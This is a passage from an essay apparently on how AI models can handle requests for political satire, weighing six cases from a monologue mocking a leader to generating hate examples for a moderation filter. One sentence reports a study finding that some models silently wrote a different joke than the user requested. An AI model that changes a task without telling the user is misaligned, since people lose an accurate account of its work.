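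One answer can be enough reason to decline, so the answers can't sensibly be added up as a score. The model should decline to write a joke that endorses a demeaning claim about a protected group, or a believable false statement about how to vote, even if the other answers are reassuring. In most other cases, the answers should affect how the model writes the joke. It might exaggerate more, replace an invented crime with a documented failure, or write one piece for everybody instead of ten for different groups.

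The model should also check what it would do if the politics were reversed. If it would write a sketch about a conservative leader's vanity, it should write one about a progressive leader's. If it would refuse to call one religious group a gang of criminals, it should refuse to say this about any other. This check can reveal a double standard, but it can't settle whether a joke is acceptable, because the model could be equally wrong both times.

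A model should tell the user when it changes a request. Kim and colleagues found that some models wrote a different joke from the one the user had asked for and didn't say so. A model can disclose the change without lecturing, in a sentence such as "I've kept the attack on the minister's record but left out the line about her religion", which lets the user disagree or rewrite the joke.

A model can improve a sketch by asking about its setting or length, but asking whether the user is a real satirist is less useful because a propagandist can also say yes. OpenAI's rules on illicit behavior similarly tell models not to ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse.

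### The questions applied to six requests

#### A monologue mocking a head of government

The model should write it, and the jokes should have some force. The target is a powerful leader, and the claim behind the jokes is likely to be a political criticism, such as that the leader breaks promises or rewards friends. A joke copied elsewhere might be unfair to the leader, but people would usually recognize it as comedy.

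The model should base the jokes on things the leader has done and exaggerate them until nobody could mistake the details for news. It can mock a failed housing policy by imagining the leader hiring a marching band to celebrate the opening of a single shed, but it shouldn't invent a believable bribe. It should also leave out jokes that demean the leader's religion, race or disability, because they would demean everyone else who shares the trait. If a user asks for such a line, the model can still write the rest of the monologue.

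The answer would change if the user wanted fake quotations to circulate as real ones, or wanted different versions designed to exploit the fears of particular groups of voters. The model could then offer an obviously comic speech for a general audience instead. The leader's party shouldn't affect the answer.

#### An extremist's speech in a comic novel

The model should help with this too, but with more care. The novel mocks the extremist, but the speech may contain hateful claims, and someone could copy it without the rest of the chapter. A polished speech with no interruptions could serve as real propaganda.

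The model can therefore write a scene instead of a freestanding speech. The speaker might contradict himself, lose his place and argue with the man who rented him the hall. The narrator can summarize the worst parts of the speech and show why some listeners are drawn to the speaker, perhaps because they are lonely or have lost their jobs. This makes the satire harder to remove, since the jokes are in the same sentences as the speech.

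A novelist might object that an extremist who is only a fool isn't frightening or believable, and that readers need to feel the speech's appeal. This is a fair criticism of many cautious responses. A model can address it by making the speaker skilled at reading the crowd, so that readers see how he manipulates people. It doesn't have to write the best possible argument for hating a real minority.

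OpenAI's rules don't list fiction among the acceptable contexts for extremist material, so it's unclear how much of the speech a model could write under them. Anthropic weighs creative value against harm, which seems to allow more. Under either approach, the answer should change if the user asks the model to remove the characters and the comedy, add a real group's contact details, or make the speech persuade real audiences. If the user shared a draft of the surrounding chapter, the model could help more easily because it could fit the speech to the plot, but a usable manifesto would still be unacceptable.

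#### A batch of "funny" memes calling a minority criminal

The model should decline. The joke targets people for belonging to a group, and without the humor it is a claim that they are criminals. A copy would carry the same message, and asking for a batch suggests that the user plans to spread it widely. The model should still decline if the user asks for only one meme, a "satire" label, a cartoon style or a different minority. It should also refuse to make a meme that calls the majority criminal.

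The model can offer an alternative that suits the user's purpose. If the user is worried about crime, it can write jokes about a mayor who keeps announcing the same police reform, or explain what the crime figures show. If the user just wants to be funny, it can suggest another subject. In OpenAI's example of a student who wants to taunt a gay classmate, the model refuses to write the taunts but offers to help the student get laughs without putting anyone down.

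The answer would change if the user wanted to mock the stereotype. The model could write a meme about a neighbor who reports a family's barbecue to the police as a suspicious gathering. The joke targets the neighbor's prejudice, and it still makes sense when the meme is copied elsewhere. A member of the minority might also want a stand-up routine about being followed around shops by security guards. The model can help without checking who the user is, because the routine would be acceptable from anyone as long as it mocked the guards.

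#### A spoof notice with a false voting date

The model should decline to write a realistic election notice with a false date. The user may intend it as an obvious joke about the other party's supporters, but a reader who misses the joke could arrive after the polls have closed, and no later correction would restore that person's vote. Official-looking notices are also easy to copy, and people have little reason to look for irony in them.

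This request shows why honesty shouldn't be judged only by what the user expects. The user knows the date is false, just as the writer of the satirical economics article knew the statistics were false, but readers of the notice may not know. OpenAI's basic prohibitions also include using its models to erode participation in civic processes, and that rule fits this request better than OpenAI's example about satirical statistics does.

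A spoof election notice can be funny and still give the correct voting date. It could mock long lines by advising voters to bring a tent, three meals and a change of clothes. It could also announce an election in an invented country where the only candidate counts the votes. If the user wants the notice for a lesson on election misinformation, the model can explain the warning signs and write an example set in the invented country.

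The model should refuse whichever party's supporters the notice would mislead. It should also refuse to write a believable false claim about where people can vote or what identification they need. Even a strong defender of political satire can accept this limit. The judge who struck down California's law on election deepfakes suggested that the state could have passed a narrower law against lies about when and where to vote.

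#### A parody of a hate group's recruiting style

The model should write a parody that makes an extremist group look ridiculous, but not a near-perfect copy of the group's recruiting material. Satire can make such a group less glamorous. However, Poe's law means that readers may mistake an unlabeled parody for sincere propaganda, and one that repeats the group's real claims in its real style would work as a recruiting advertisement.

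One solution is to keep the propaganda techniques but change the cause. In its example about the Islamic State, OpenAI lets a model explain that the group's pamphlets set "us" against "them", promise belonging and push for quick action. A parody could use the same techniques to recruit for a secret army against people who put milk in their tea before the water. Readers would recognize the false urgency and flattery, and anyone who copied the text would not be spreading a hateful claim about a real group.

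Some satirists will find this too indirect, because it doesn't attack the group itself. The model can also name the group and make its members the joke. For example, the recruiter might promise brotherhood while the existing members refuse to share a car. This version has a clearer political target and still gives a real recruiter nothing useful.

The model should stop if the user wants the group's actual slogans, its contact details, or a text that real members couldn't distinguish from their own. A text that fools committed members could also attract people who are thinking of joining, even if the user truthfully says the aim is to embarrass extremists.

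#### A moderator's request for examples to train a filter

This is the hardest of the six requests, because the purpose is good but the material would be hateful. A filter needs examples of implicit hate to learn from, and researchers have used machine-generated ones. A refusal could leave the filter worse at protecting people. But a large collection of new hateful jokes that contain no slurs would also be useful to a propagandist, and a general-purpose chatbot usually can't check who is asking.

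OpenAI's 2025 rules allow a model to translate, summarize or classify hateful posts that a moderator supplies, and OpenAI names content moderation as a legitimate reason to do this. It reasons that helping with text the user already has adds little risk. But the model shouldn't write new hateful material, even for research that seems legitimate.

Under this rule, a model can still label the moderator's posts, explain which stereotype each one relies on, and point out cases where people might reasonably disagree. It can also write the harmless half of the training set, including satire that mocks bigots, educational uses of sensitive words, and ordinary jokes that resemble hateful ones. Filters need these examples too, because they often block such material by mistake. The model can show how a hateful comparison works by making up examples about the residents of an imaginary town, but a filter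 trained only on those might miss attacks on real groups.

A job title in the user's message shouldn't change the answer, because anyone can type one. A verified arrangement with researchers would be a better reason to write new hateful examples. A developer could give an approved research team access to a separate system, limit the number of examples, record who uses them and require secure storage. OpenAI's root rules don't allow this in an ordinary conversation, so the company would have to arrange it outside those rules. It should first check whether existing collections contain enough examples, since researchers have published several large ones.
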